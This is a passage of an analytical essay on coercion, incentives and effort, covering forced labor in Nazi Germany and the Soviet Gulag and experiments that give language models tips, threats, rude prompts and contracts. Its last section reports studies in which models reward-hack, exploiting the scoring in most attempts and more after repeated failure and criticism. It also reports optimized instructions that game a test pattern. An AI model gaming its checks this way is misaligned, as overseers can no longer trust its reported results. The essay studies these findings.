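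Coercion always lowers the combined welfare of worker and employer, because the worker loses more than the employer gains, and the employer also has to pay for the guns. If guns are cheap enough, employers push workers so hard that the last unit of effort harms the worker more than its output is worth. Acemoglu and Wolitzky therefore accept the economic historians Fogel and Engerman's view that slavery in the American South was productive, but reject the inference that it was efficient.

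The model allows for other explanations of hard work under coercion, but it leaves out resentment. It assumes that effort is equally burdensome to the worker whether or not the employer uses guns. The result that coercion always raises effort depends partly on this assumption, which Frey would dispute. The historical evidence is also mixed. Gregory and Harrison (2004), in *Accumulation and Labor Coercion Under Late Stalinism*, believe that the Soviet economy did better after Stalin's successors eased coercion.

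In an extension of Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, workers can change how productive they are. Suppose an enslaved mechanic gets better at running his owner's mill. His value to the owner rises but his alternatives stay the same, so the owner demands more effort, uses more coercion and leaves him worse off. If he instead learns a trade that he could practice in a distant city, his alternatives improve and the owner coerces him less, and he benefits from both. Coerced workers therefore have reason to learn skills that would help them elsewhere, to stay mediocre at their current job, and even to sabotage the employer's equipment.

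### Can captives withdraw goodwill?

The hidden costs of control that Falk and Kosfeld measured depend on workers giving some effort voluntarily, reading control as a message from the principal, and having some way to give less. Each of these conditions is in doubt for unfree workers.

Many captives probably have no goodwill to lose, like the Zurich agents who would have given almost nothing if left free. However, some take pride in a craft, and some do their share so that fellow prisoners don't have to do it for them. Others may work harder in return for a guard's small kindnesses, which would be gift exchange in Akerlof's sense. Miller and Smith describe a related account of Soviet industry by the economic historian Paul Gregory, in which workers made less effort when they were paid less than they considered fair. Gregory thinks Stalin recognized in the early 1930s that falling productivity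 would not recover unless people had more to consume. Even under the threat of the camps, these workers seem to have been able to withhold effort.

The Zurich agents minded the minimum only when the principal's choice revealed something about him. Captives already know they are not trusted, so they are unlikely to learn much from an extra guard. Schnedler and Vadovic's theory of guilt also implies that extra control would have little effect on captives, since a captor's expectations of them can hardly fall further.

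But captives can tell a harsh master from a mild one. They know how other overseers behave and may well react to a beating that is harsher than customary or that punishes something nobody could have prevented. Like the New Jersey police, they may judge their treatment against what they expected, even when they expected little. For the same reason, captives might notice an act of trust more than free workers do.

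A field hand in a gang had little opportunity to give less effort, because the driver could see at once who fell behind. Captives also risk far more by resisting than the Zurich agents, whom no one could punish. But where the principal checks only part of the work, captives can do the rest badly, damage tools or hide what they are good at. They can look for the least dangerous form of protest, as Belot and Schröder's students did by coming back late.

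A captive can also do more harm than an agent in the Zurich game, whose worst option was to give nothing. A captive who breaks a plow leaves the owner worse off than one who does nothing. So harsh control might hurt the principal by provoking damage, even when captives have no voluntary effort to withdraw.

Bad work by captives doesn't prove crowding-out. A worker with no feelings about her overseer will also be careless where he isn't looking, and Acemoglu and Wolitzky's workers hide their skill out of self-interest. Separating resentment from calculation would require tightening control over one part of a job, leaving the risks and rewards of the other parts unchanged, and checking whether work on those parts got worse. Herz and Zihlmann did something close to this, but with online workers who could quit at any time.

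### Experiments without a way out

No published laboratory experiment seems to have removed people's right to refuse or quit and then measured how well they worked under more or less control. Ethics rules normally require that participants be free to withdraw.

An experiment by Rizzolli and Tremewan (2018) comes closest to studying workers who cannot leave. Participants had a chance to steal, and those whom the experimenters convicted had to do a tedious task. The experiment tested whether this deterred theft as well as a fine of the same monetary value, and whether strict or lenient procedures for convicting people worked better. Because it tested the threat of compulsory work, we can learn little from it about how hard people work once they have to do it. In Falk and Kosfeld's game, the agents could not turn down the job, but nobody could hurt them, and they could lose only a few francs.

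In the survey of American prisoners that CLASP cites, some could not be punished for declining to work. Researchers could therefore compare the quality of similar work in prisons that punish refusal and prisons that don't. But the prisons probably also differ in pay, security and the kinds of people they hold, any of which could affect how well prisoners work.

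## Forced labor in wartime Germany and the Soviet camps

During the Second World War, Germany forced millions of foreigners to work in its mines, factories and fields, and the Soviet Union used camp prisoners to mine coal and smelt nickel. Managers in both countries could punish workers severely, but they also offered food, money or shorter sentences for good work, and they came to rely on these rewards more. This shift doesn't establish that managers had noticed coercion destroying the workers' motivation, which would mean that control has hidden costs for captives as well as for the students in Zurich. The captives were also hungry, often ill and often new to the work, and each of these lowers output even in workers who don't resent their treatment.

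### Who worked in Germany, and on what terms

Spoerer's *Forced Labor in the Third Reich* (2010) estimates that Germany brought in about 13.5 million foreign workers during the war, of whom at most a fifth came voluntarily. Late in the war, almost 9 million forced laborers were in the country: nearly 6 million civilians, 2.2 million prisoners of war and about 700,000 camp inmates. Including the occupied territories, the total comes to about 25 million, according to *Forced laborers*, a page by nsdoku, a Munich museum of the Nazi period.

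Workers from neutral or friendly countries could go home, so Spoerer does not count them as forced laborers. For everyone else, pay and food depended largely on the Nazi racial hierarchy, which put northern and western Europeans above Slavs, and Jews and Roma at the bottom.

| Group | Pay or legal protection | Food |
|---|---|---|
| Western European civilians | Same wage as Germans for the same work | Could buy extra with their wages |
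| Polish civilians | German wage minus a special 15 percent tax, room and board | Less and worse than western workers, but most lived on farms, where there was more to eat |
| Soviet civilians | German wage minus a higher special tax, room and board | Constant hunger, mostly in industry |
| Western prisoners of war | Geneva Convention, partly or mostly observed | Better than the eastern groups |
| Soviet prisoners of war | No protection | Constant hunger |
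| Italian military internees | Partial protection at best | Constant hunger |
| Camp inmates | Nothing at first, later a little camp money | Constant hunger |

Skilled German and western European workers took home 40 to 50 marks a week, while Polish and Soviet civilian workers kept a few marks at most.

The Geneva Convention let a country put prisoners of war to work, but not in the arms industry or in dangerous jobs. Germany followed these rules only for certain Western soldiers, according to *Groups of Forced Labourers*, a text on the educational website Bildung NS-Zwangsarbeit. After Italy made peace with the Allies in September 1943, Germany captured about half a million Italian soldiers. It called them "military internees" to get around the convention, according to a blog post by Antidismal (2012).

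Soviet soldiers fared worse. The German army let 2 million of its 3.35 million Soviet prisoners starve to death in the first months of the 1941 invasion. Hitler decided to use Soviet prisoners as workers in Germany only in late October of that year.

### Output per worker

It is hard to compare forced laborers with Germans in these years, because the army kept drafting German workers and the arms ministry was reorganizing production. For the Ruhr, Germany's main coal district, there is a careful measurement from the previous world war. Jopp (2021), in *War, Coal, and Forced Labor*, used data on all the mines there and estimates that a typical prisoner of war produced 32 percent as much as a regular miner. In a mine where a fifth of the workers were prisoners, average output per worker would then be

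0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.32 ≈ 0.86

or 14 percent lower than without them. Jopp attributes 36 percent of the wartime fall in productivity at mines with prisoners to their employment, and he finds that violence was not a powerful incentive. The estimate does not reveal why the prisoners produced so little. Many had presumably never worked underground.

The price German firms paid for camp inmates during the Second World War is indirect evidence of how much the inmates produced. From October 1942, firms paid the state 4 marks a day for an unskilled inmate and 6 for a skilled one, or 45 to 65 percent of a German worker's pay. Ignoring the cost of housing and training, a firm that paid half a German wage broke even if the inmate produced half as much as a German. Many firms competed for inmates, so they probably expected to do at least that well.

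But we can learn little from this about what inmates produced. The firms often had no German workers to hire instead, and many needed forced laborers to fill profitable arms contracts. Spoerer writes that some firms took camp inmates mainly to move valuable machinery underground, where it would be safe from air raids.

### Rations tied to output

In February 1944, the German high command passed on an order from Hitler to introduce "performance rations" for the Italian internees. Companies were to base food rations on output and cut them for whole work units that did too little. Bildung NS-Zwangsarbeit's *Orders and letters* reproduces the circular that brought the order to the Ruhr mines in May. Companies could decide what counted as poor work, and some had already been cutting rations on their own initiative.

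Many of the Italians had arrived malnourished and ill. Employers accused them of laziness, but they were too weak for the work. Cutting their food as punishment made them even weaker, so their output fell further, whatever the effect on their willingness to work.

Linking food to output often could not raise production when the total amount of food stayed the same. Suppose a man needs 1,500 calories a day to stay alive and produces one unit of output for every 500 calories above that. Two men who eat 2,500 each produce two units each. If the mine moves 500 calories from the slower man to the faster one, they produce one and three units, so the total is still four. If it moves another 500, the slower man produces nothing and the faster one produces four. Performance rations raise output only if they get more work out of people who have been holding back, or if the stronger workers turn food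 into work more efficiently.

Camp inmates worked as little as possible to save their strength, and Spoerer notes that forcing all of them to work harder would have required far more guards. In 1942, managers at the chemical company I.G. Farben's construction site next to Auschwitz therefore proposed rewards, under the cynical slogan "women, chow, freedom". In May 1943, the SS, which ran the camps, approved extra food and brothel visits for above-average work, but not release.

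The inmates could spend the camp money they earned on writing paper, toothpowder and cigarette papers but not on food, and output did not rise as the company had hoped. By late 1944, chemical firms in the region were openly saying that food, unlike money, was clearly linked to performance. They decided to hand out food according to output, which would have kept the fitter prisoners alive at the expense of the weaker ones, but the Red Army arrived soon afterwards.

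The scheme offered inmates the wrong rewards, so its failure is poor evidence that they had lost all interest in rewards. It also ran in a camp where between 23,000 and 30,000 of about 35,000 prisoners died. I.G. Farben had negotiated a 5 percent limit on the share of sick inmates, and the SS sent those above the limit back to the main camp and replaced them.

The German authorities seem to have reached the same conclusion about Soviet civilians. According to Spoerer, they recognized that better food and higher wages could raise output proportionally more than costs. They raised these workers' pay to roughly the Polish level in March 1944 and their rations to those of other prisoners of war in August. It is unclear how much of this reached the workers, because managers and corrupt kitchen staff often ignored the new rules.

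### Slow work and sabotage

Employers most often reported workers for "labor contract violation", which covered almost any breach of the rules. Some offenders spent three to eight weeks in a "work education camp", where conditions were about as bad as in a concentration camp, and then returned to their old jobs. Firms hoped that seeing these badly mistreated people would discipline the other workers. Spoerer thinks this doubtless had some success, so fear could still get more work out of people, though nobody measured how much.

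Acts of sabotage were rare. The former head of the foreigners' division in the German security police estimated after the war that foreigners had committed about 6,800 a year. By January 1944 there were 8.6 million foreign workers and prisoners of war in Germany, according to a 1945 International Labour Office study. That is roughly one act a year for every thousand workers, or a little more in the earlier years, when there were fewer workers.

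The police could count only the acts they discovered and chose to call sabotage. A weld done badly on purpose looks the same as one done badly out of exhaustion. The police attributed nearly all known cases to personal rather than political motives. Personal motives could include private quarrels as well as anger at a brutal foreman, which is the kind of resentment that matters here.

Prisoners who built the V-1 and V-2 weapons at an underground factory in central Germany organized sabotage. They believed the weapons might win the war for Germany, which would have threatened their families and their own chance of release. Many of the weapons missed their targets, but new weapons built by starving people in a tunnel might have failed often even without sabotage. The prisoners had this reason to damage the weapons however strictly the guards controlled them, so workers who were treated well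 might have done the same.

### Norms, rations and sentence credits at Norilsk

The nickel plant at Norilsk, above the Arctic Circle, was among the most important projects of the Gulag, the police administration that ran the Soviet camps. Norilsk held 92,000 prisoners at its peak in 1951. In *Coercion versus Motivation*, Borodkin and Ertz draw on camp records and survivors' memoirs to reconstruct how managers there punished and rewarded prisoners. Their study appears in a volume of archival research edited by Paul Gregory and Valery Lazarev.

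Every job had an output norm, the amount of work prisoners had to complete. The norms were the same as in civilian industry, even though the work took place in the Arctic. Prisoners who fell short usually got less food. Those who exceeded the norm got more, and the best could also earn boots, a better bed, or the first turn at the newspapers in the camp library. A prisoner who refused to work could spend twenty days in isolation or face criminal charges.

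Managers were cautious about cutting rations, because a weakened prisoner could not meet the next output norm either. Dysentery and tuberculosis often followed such cuts. Managers also frequently applied rewards and penalties to a whole work brigade, so one prisoner's output affected what the others ate. This gave prisoners a reason to watch one another, at no cost to the camp.

It also gave them a reason to cheat together. Every camp fought against *tufta*, the prisoners' word for faked work. The simplest way for a hungry brigade to earn a full ration was to have someone record work it had not done, which required at least as much loyalty to fellow prisoners as real work did.

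The strongest reward was a shorter sentence. Under a system of work credits, which the camps used widely in the 1930s, prisoners got two or more days off their sentences for each day they exceeded the norm. Like the promise of freedom in Fenoaltea's account of slavery, this reward took nothing from the camps until prisoners collected it. In the summer of 1939 Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, abolished the system because the best prisoners were leaving after serving half or a third of their sentences. He also cancelled the credits prisoners had already earned.

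Credits returned to Norilsk in May 1950, and by then its managers badly wanted them. Within three weeks, the managers complained that the official scale was too strict because miners in the Arctic could exceed the norm only by superhuman effort. The director drew up a more generous scale and used it without waiting for Moscow's final approval. It gave a miner a credit of 1.5 days for meeting the monthly norm and 3 days for exceeding it by more than 20 percent.

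However, of 25,000 "free" workers at Norilsk's production sites in 1950, about 20,000 were former prisoners, exiles or people whom the state had settled there, and many of them could not leave.

### From bonuses to wages

Before 1950, Norilsk paid prisoners small bonuses that averaged about 2 rubles a day. Managers treated these payments mainly as a cost. In 1937 they replaced some of the money with "bonus bread" and cut the basic ration by 400 grams to supply it, so prisoners had to earn food they used to get anyway. In the 1940s managers regularly spent less on bonuses than planned because the savings looked good in their reports.

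Food seems to have mattered more to prisoners than money, as it did near Auschwitz. In 1942, an imprisoned engineer named Gayevsky suggested an improvement worth 185,100 rubles to the plant. He received 100 rubles and the right to eat engineers' meals, and his memoir suggests that the meals mattered more to him.

In April 1950, the Soviet government introduced wages throughout the ordinary camps, with rates based on those for civilians. At Norilsk in 1952, the average prisoner received about 225 rubles a month after deductions for food, clothing and taxes. That was about 15 percent of what civilians earned in comparable jobs, although prisoners also received food and housing. Almost 5,000 prisoners got more than 500 rubles a month, while more than 8,000 got less than 75.

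Norilsk officials reported in 1952 that wages had made prisoners, especially skilled ones, work much better. They gave no series of output figures to support this, and they could not separate the effect of wages from that of the sentence credits, which had returned just a month after the wages.

*Compensation Versus Coercion in the Soviet GULAG*, by Borodkin and Ertz, gives figures for other camps. The table shows the results that officials attributed to the new wages. Vorkuta was a coal-mining complex in the far north.

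| Measure | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker, Gulag | 8,219 rubles (first quarter of 1951) | 9,394 rubles (second quarter of 1951) |
| Output per worker per day, Vorkuta | 33.98 rubles (first half of 1950) | 36.43 rubles (second half of 1950) |
| Share of prisoners in production, Vorkuta | 57.7% | 65.2% |
| Food sales in the camp's shops, Vorkuta | 2.2 million rubles | 11.5 million rubles |

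The Gulag's output per worker rose by 14.3 percent within three months, but this compares two quarters with wages, which had already existed for most of a year before the first. The later quarter also includes spring, when outdoor work is easier. Prisoners had more reason to fake their results once pay depended on them, and an official review from 1951 acknowledged "all kinds of forgery", including by prisoners who kept the records and were threatened by gangs. If extra padding accounted for 5 percent of the later figure, the real rise was about 9 percent.

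At Vorkuta, output per worker rose by 7 percent and a larger share of the prisoners went to work. Together, these changes imply a rise of about 21 percent in output per prisoner. Again, the earlier period probably includes some months with wages, which would make the real effect larger, but the camp's director had an interest in reporting success.

The most telling change in the table is the last one, a fivefold rise in spending on food by prisoners at Vorkuta. When he argued for wages, Sergei Kruglov, the minister responsible for the camps, had written that prisoners would buy extra food and grow stronger, which would increase the number fit for work. Wages might therefore have raised output by improving prisoners' diets, even if nobody worked more willingly.

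Prisoners still did worse than civilians. In 1951, 27.4 percent of the ministry's prisoners missed their norms, compared with 10.9 percent of its civilian workers. At one hydropower project, the figures were 69.2 and 8 percent. But the civilians were not entirely free either. *Forced Labor in Soviet Industry*, a chapter in Gregory and Lazarev's volume, describes how decrees of 1940 brought more coercion into ordinary workplaces, alongside pay incentives.

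### Why managers turned to rewards

The record does not fit well with the idea that managers turned to rewards because coercion had ruined motivation. If they had, we would expect them to introduce rewards after the harshest periods and to mention the problem. Soviet camps offered sentence credits and bonuses in the 1930s, and Beria abolished the credits just as he was making the regime stricter. He objected to the number of prisoners freed through the credits and did not claim that they failed to motivate anyone.

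Officials who asked for prisoners to be paid wages after the war gave more practical reasons. In 1948 the head of one enterprise blamed falling productivity on the end of rationing, because prisoners no longer earned extra hot meals for exceeding their norms. A deputy minister pointed to the rising cost of food and clothing, which the camps could no longer cover from what prisoners produced. Kruglov was short of prisoners and needed more work from each one. None of the officials Borodkin and Ertz quote says that harsh treatment made prisoners unwilling to work. They might not have dared to, and "insufficient incentives" could be a polite way of saying it.

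The shortage of labor was also decisive in Germany. The state relied more on foreign workers as the army drafted more Germans, and it improved the treatment of Soviet civilians partly to win their support against the advancing Red Army.

Managers would have had reason to offer rewards even if their workers had felt no resentment. Under the condition for captives, a manager with too few guards needs large rewards or harsh punishments. The usual punishment was cutting food, but a prisoner whose food is cut too far can't work at all. Beyond that point, the manager had to offer larger rewards or hire more guards, and guards were expensive. Kruglov complained that prisoners cost other ministries more than civilian workers did because they needed so many guards.

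Low output has several explanations besides resentment, and the two cases support them to different degrees.

Hunger is the best-supported explanation for low output. In the Ruhr, workers did less when they had less food. The chemical firms near Auschwitz saw a clear connection between food and work, and German officials expected large gains from feeding Soviet civilians better. The effects of hunger are hard to separate from those of illness. At Norilsk, where prisoners were healthier than in other Soviet camps, an average of 5.5 percent died in 1942 and 1943, compared with 25 percent across the camps. Norilsk also kept a larger share of its prisoners at work. But doctors had screened prisoners for the Arctic before they were sent there, so Norilsk's better results partly reflect this selection.

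Lack of skill and poor use of skills also matter. Inmates in German factories needed up to several weeks to learn even simple tasks. In 1940, Norilsk employed only 623 of its 1,200 specialists in their own field. Gregory and Harrison argue that the atmosphere of coercion made Soviet officials more likely to misallocate labor and capital. In their view, then, coercion also does harm through officials' decisions, apart from its effect on workers' motivation.

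Poor equipment is less well documented. The SS tried to make weapons inside two of its camps in 1942 and gave up within months, partly because it could not get enough machines and tools. At Norilsk, prisoners did most of the heavy construction work while free workers mostly worked in production, so a gap in output between them would partly reflect the difference in jobs.

Falsified records make prisoners look more productive than they were and can make a new reward seem to work. A labor shortage explains why managers changed their methods, but it doesn't by itself explain why a prisoner produced little.

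### What resentment would look like

Low output has all these possible explanations, so it can't show on its own that captives resented control. Comparing checked with unchecked work, as Herz and Zihlmann did, would be a better test. For example, a mine might count the tons a prisoner sends up but not how much rock he leaves in the coal. If the coal contained more rock after overseers began beating people who missed the norm, resentment would be one possible reason.

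However, a starving prisoner who has to dig faster to avoid a beating has less energy left to pick out the rock, so the unchecked work would get worse even if he felt nothing toward the overseer. To rule this out, a researcher should look at unchecked work that takes almost no effort, such as warning a foreman that a machine is about to fail or that a batch of rubber is bad. If prisoners stopped giving such warnings after treatment became harsher, exhaustion would be a weak explanation, and so would fear, unless the foreman punished people who brought bad news.

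The cancellation of sentence credits in 1939 might have offered another test of how a broken promise affects effort. Two prisoners with the same job, rations and rules from then on could have lost very different amounts of credit, one a few weeks and the other more than a year. Neither could now shorten his sentence by ordinary good work. If those who lost more also cut their output more, the broken promise would be a likely cause. New Jersey police similarly did less after a ruling that fell short of their demands. The comparison between prisoners would have to allow for health, since those with the most credits had also worked the hardest. Camps kept records of output and sentences, but Borodkin and Ertz do not report this comparison for Norilsk, and the war soon changed rations and working hours.

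In 1944, Germany replaced the "OST" badge that Soviet civilian workers had to wear with small triangles that showed their ethnic group. The new badge was less insulting but did not improve the workers' food or skills, so any change in their work that followed would point to how they felt about their treatment. But the authorities raised rations and pay around the same time, and many of the workers never learned what they were now entitled to.

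## Language models offered pay, threats and contracts

Every case so far concerns people, who get tired and can suffer. Users have tried some of the same methods on language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to continue whatever text a user supplies. They have promised the models tips, threatened them and insulted them in the hope of better answers. Researchers have tested whether this works, and have also put models into games about contracts and costly effort.

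### What effort can mean for a model

In the efficiency-wage condition, e is the burden of the work to the worker. Nobody has established that a language model bears any such burden, so researchers measure something else and call it effort. Some count correct answers. Others measure how much reasoning a model writes before it answers, or count tokens, the short chunks of text that models read and write and that companies usually bill by. In games, effort is a number the model gives.

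These measures can give different results. A long answer may be padding, and a correct one may come from ability rather than extra work. A number chosen in a game is the weakest measure. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a prompt (the text that a user gives a model) in which the model has $100 and can send any part of it to another player, who receives three times that amount. The model must reply with a single whole number. Replying "90" takes no more computation than replying "10", and no real money changes hands.

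Tokens come closest to effort in the economic sense, because somebody pays for them. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, analyze an agent who does a job for a principal by choosing a model and a number of tokens, x, neither of which the principal can see. Accuracy rises with x but levels off:

accuracy = M × (1 − e^(−kx))

Here M is the best the model can do, k is how fast it gets there, and e is the mathematical constant, not the cost of effort. If the agent keeps a share α of the value of the work and pays c per token, the most profitable number of tokens is

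x = (1/k) × ln(αMk/c)

Suppose M is 80 percent, k is 0.001 and c is 0.0032 percentage points per token. An agent with a 10 percent share buys about 920 tokens and reaches 48 percent accuracy, which leaves the principal 43.2 points. With a 20 percent share, the agent buys about 1,600 tokens and reaches 64 percent, leaving the principal 51.2 points. With 40 percent, the agent buys about 2,300 tokens and reaches 72 percent, but the principal again keeps only 43.2 points. The principal therefore does best to offer 20 percent. If the share is below 4 percent, the agent buys no tokens.

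Sreenivas and Larson fitted such curves to real models and then simulated the principal and agent with simple learning programs that try options and repeat the profitable ones. The simulated principal and agent both settled close to the predicted contract. In this analysis, the contract pays whoever chooses the model and covers its bill, which could be a firm or another piece of software. The model that writes the answer is treated as a tool and receives none of the proceeds.

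### Why a promised tip is not a wage

The same distinction applies when a user adds "I'll tip you $100" to a prompt. The user normally has no way to pay the model, which has no account to receive money. Any real payment goes to the company that runs the model. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation* (2024) gives the example of a healthcare provider that pays a firm per token to write medical summaries with the firm's most advanced model. The firm can secretly use a cheaper model and keep the difference, so the paper proposes paying the firm based on measured quality.

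Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, sets three conditions that a reward must meet to count as an incentive for an AI agent, and a promised tip meets none of them. The principal must be able to set the reward as a definite quantity that the agent can observe before acting. The reward must depend on checked results rather than on the agent's own claim of success. It must also change what the agent can do or what it gets.

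Offering a tip can change a language model's answer, because the output depends on all the text in the prompt. A sentence about the weather might change it too, so the change doesn't show that the model works for money. During training, scores for the model's answers do change the model, making answers like the high-scoring ones more likely, but nothing in an ordinary conversation does this.

Su also gives a reason why threats of dismissal should be empty for most models. Suppose an AI agent's payoff is 8 per task if it works and 10 if it slacks, and the principal ends the relationship for good after any slacking. If δ is the weight that the AI agent's choices give to the next task relative to the current one, working is at least as good when

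8/(1 − δ) ≥ 10, or δ ≥ 0.2.

A model that starts every conversation afresh has a δ of zero, so it has no future job to lose. Su argues that memory and a continuing account could raise δ. Su's argument applies Shapiro and Stiglitz's reasoning to assumed payoffs, and does not show whether any real model behaves as if it had them.

### Tips and threats in the prompt

The idea of tipping language models spread through a social media post in late 2023. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) tested it on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Meta's Llama 2. The prompts ended with a promise of $1, $10, $100 or $1,000 for a perfect response, or with the remark "I won't tip by the way." That remark is a useful control because it mentions money without promising any. If it changed the answers as much as a promise of $1,000 did, the promise itself would not be the cause. Other early studies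 reported that emotional wording changed what models wrote, and using tips and threats in prompts became common advice.

In 2025, Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick, Lilach Mollick and Dan Shapiro of the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania tested the advice, partly in response to Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who had said that models tend to do better under threat. *Prompting Science Report 3* describes how they tried promising tips and making threats on two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. One covered graduate-level science and the other had difficult questions from several fields. On average, neither tips nor threats made a significant difference.

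The averages hid large differences on individual questions, some in each direction. Chance accounts for part of any such spread. If a model gets a question right half of the time, and a researcher asks it 25 times with a threat and 25 times without, the two scores will differ by 20 percentage points or more about one time in five, even if the threat does nothing. Meincke and colleagues nevertheless conclude that wording can matter for particular questions, but that a user cannot tell in advance whether it will help or hurt. A principal therefore cannot exploit these differences unless she already knows the answers.

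Benchmark questions test whether a threat improves honest work, but a principal might also worry that threats encourage cheating. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) applies ideas from criminology to reward hacking, in which a model gets credit by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. The three models that cheated (GPT-5.6, DeepSeek and Qwen) did so in 68 percent of attempts without added pressure and in 67 percent under a threat of shutdown. After repeated failure and criticism, the rate rose to 86 percent.

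The treatment combined criticism with failure, so the increase may be retaliation against a harsh boss or a response to evidence that the honest route doesn't work. A test that varied the criticism and kept the failures the same could tell the two apart. The researchers also devised their comparison after seeing their main results, and they ask readers to treat it as descriptive.

The same experiment included a guardian cue, named after the criminological idea that a watchful presence deters offenders. With the cue, GPT-5.6 cheated in 75 percent of attempts instead of 97 percent. DeepSeek and Qwen did not clearly respond. The drop for GPT-5.6 resembles the disciplining effect of monitoring, though the model still cheated in most attempts. The result doesn't show whether the cue had hidden costs, which would appear as worse work on something the guardian couldn't see.

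### Polite and rude requests

Studies of politeness are more relevant to fair treatment, though they too mainly measure accuracy. Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, rewrote 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones and gave them to ChatGPT-4o. It answered 80.8 percent correctly when the prompt was very polite and 84.8 percent when it was very rude, whereas earlier studies had found that rudeness hurt performance.

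The four-point gap is two questions out of 50, and another 50 questions might reverse it. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a larger test of the same model, in which ChatGPT-4o answered 570 questions ten times in each tone. It got 88.5 percent right when the prompts were very polite and 88.6 percent when they were flattering. Accuracy on the flattering prompts ranged from 88.1 to 89.3 percent between runs, a much wider gap than the one between the two tones.

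That study also counted tokens, so it has two possible measures of effort. Flattering prompts used 290.6 tokens per question and very polite ones 286.3, a difference of 1.5 percent. Most of this difference comes from two of the ten flattering runs, without which the flattering average would be 287.9. The differences in both measures are noise, so neither is evidence of gratitude.

Tests on other models also mostly found little effect. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) compared very polite, neutral and very rude prompts in six subjects on GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. Very rude prompts tended to do slightly worse than the others, the opposite of Dobariya and Kumar's result. The difference was statistically significant only in a few humanities subjects, particularly philosophy and professional law, and never for Gemini. It nearly disappeared when all subjects were combined.

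Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, used 1,500 prompts in three languages and found larger effects that varied with the model, the language and the earlier conversation. Llama was the most sensitive model, with performance varying by 11.5 percent depending on tone, while hostile prompts affected GPT less. If models responded to respect as workers are supposed to, kindness should help in every language. Because the effect changes with the language, it more likely reflects the texts the model learned from.

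### Real resources instead of promises

Su compared incentive wording in prompts with resources that AI agents can use. Two models worked on 60 personal-assistant tasks with results a computer could check, in 240 runs. The incentive wording had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62, so a difference of that size would often occur by chance). In the same experiment, when a program allocated resources to the tasks, success on the hardest group rose from 60 to 100 percent.

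If half of the runs included incentive wording and about 70 percent succeeded, the test could easily have missed a true improvement of under 12 percentage points. But its null result for wording agrees with the Wharton team's much larger test.

Providing real resources also raised costs to 4.8 times their previous level, so each success on the hardest tasks cost 4.8 units (4.8/1.0) instead of about 1.7 (1/0.6). The extra spending would lower the cost per success only if the cheaper setting succeeded less than 21 percent of the time (1/4.8). A user might still pay more for reliability.

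It is doubtful that this was an incentive. The resources in Su's scheme include a more capable model and more computation for reasoning, which improve results whether or not the AI agent responds to rewards. A clerk who gets a better computer will also process more payments, but that isn't gift exchange. To show an incentive effect, researchers would have to promise the resources for later, make them depend on checked results, and find that the work improves before the AI agent receives them.

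Su's paper also contains a simulation in which rewards and checks together did much better than a fixed prompt, while bonuses without checks led only to false claims of success. The simulated AI agent is a formula that maximizes its payoff, so it responds to rewards by assumption. Like Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, the simulation shows what follows if the worker is calculating.

### Costly help for another player

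Some games do give models a reason to weigh the cost of helping. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) had models play a game in which helping is costly and mainly benefits someone else. Each player faces a choice with a hidden dangerous option that only the other player can uncover. A player can either answer an easy question of its own for 0.35 points, or give that up and pay a fee k to find the dangerous option in the other player's choice and warn about it.

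In one version, Malenfant scripted the partner's behavior so that paying the fee always led to success for the team, worth 1 point in total. The model received a share α of that point. Helping was therefore better for the model itself only when

α − k > 0.35, or α > 0.35 + k.

At a fee of 0.10, helping costs 0.45 points and creates 1 point, so the pair always gains. The helper gains only if its share is above 45 percent. Each model made 3,015 decisions at nine fees. The table shows how often three models paid to help when they would lose 0.05 points, break even or gain 0.05 points by helping.

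| Model | Slightly worse off | Break-even | Slightly better off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 100% | 100% |

Sol and Nemotron behaved almost exactly like the selfish agent in economic theory, unlike Muse Spark 1.1 and Fable 5. Muse Spark 1.1 paid to help more often when its share was larger, but did so more than half of the time throughout. Fable 5 paid to help in 98 percent of the cases in which it lost by doing so. It had correctly identified the better-paying option every time it was asked, so it hadn't miscalculated. In some of its written explanations, it mentioned the loss and gave priority to keeping the other player safe.

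Opus is the odd case because it must have helped more often when it stood to lose more. It helped in 46 percent of all the decisions in which helping was a private loss, but in only 15 percent of those in which the loss was slight. Neither a selfish agent nor one that weighs its own loss against a fixed concern for others would do that. Possibly the model followed its usual concern for safety when its share was too small to matter, but calculated its payoff when the share was close to break-even. Gneezy and Rustichini's participants likewise did worse for a tiny payment than for none. This explanation is a guess about a single model, and Malenfant does not propose it.

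The models' apparent generosity also depended on the setup. Fable looked selfless in the scripted version but selfish in the full game, where its partner was another copy of the model and success was uncertain. In the full game, it helped in 56 percent of cases when the fee was zero and in only 6 percent when the fee was 0.15.

Malenfant then let an automatic procedure rewrite the instructions, guided only by the score. The success rate of Muse's teams rose from 22 to 100 percent, while the share of cases in which helping was worthwhile fell from 51 percent to almost none. The new instructions exploited the fact that the most attractive option in the game was always the dangerous one. When Malenfant removed this pattern, success fell to 12.5 percent. A principal who checked only the results would have seen a perfect team until the tasks changed, much as an employer who counts skipped photographs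 can miss errors in the rest of the work.

### Contracts, trust and published results

Kirshner, Pan and Wu (2025), in *The AI Agent's Dilemma*, tested something closer to an employment contract. Their models chose among trust, incentive and bonus contracts, the three kinds that Fehr, Klein and Schmidt had offered people in 2007. The models' training data probably includes the 2007 article and many summaries of it, so a model that offers a bonus may be working out that a bonus pays better or may be repeating the published finding that it does.

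Many other studies have the same weakness. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) adapted its six games from a published study of human cooperation and punishment. *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (2023) asked GPT-4 to predict how often people would be generous in a game whose wording varied. In the published experiment, 5 percent of people acted generously when the options used the word "boost" and 29 percent when they used "steal", though the payoffs were identical. GPT-4 predicted that the wording would have some effect, but it could have inferred this from how people use the words or learned it from the published article. A good prediction of what people do is also not evidence of how the model itself would respond to the same treatment.

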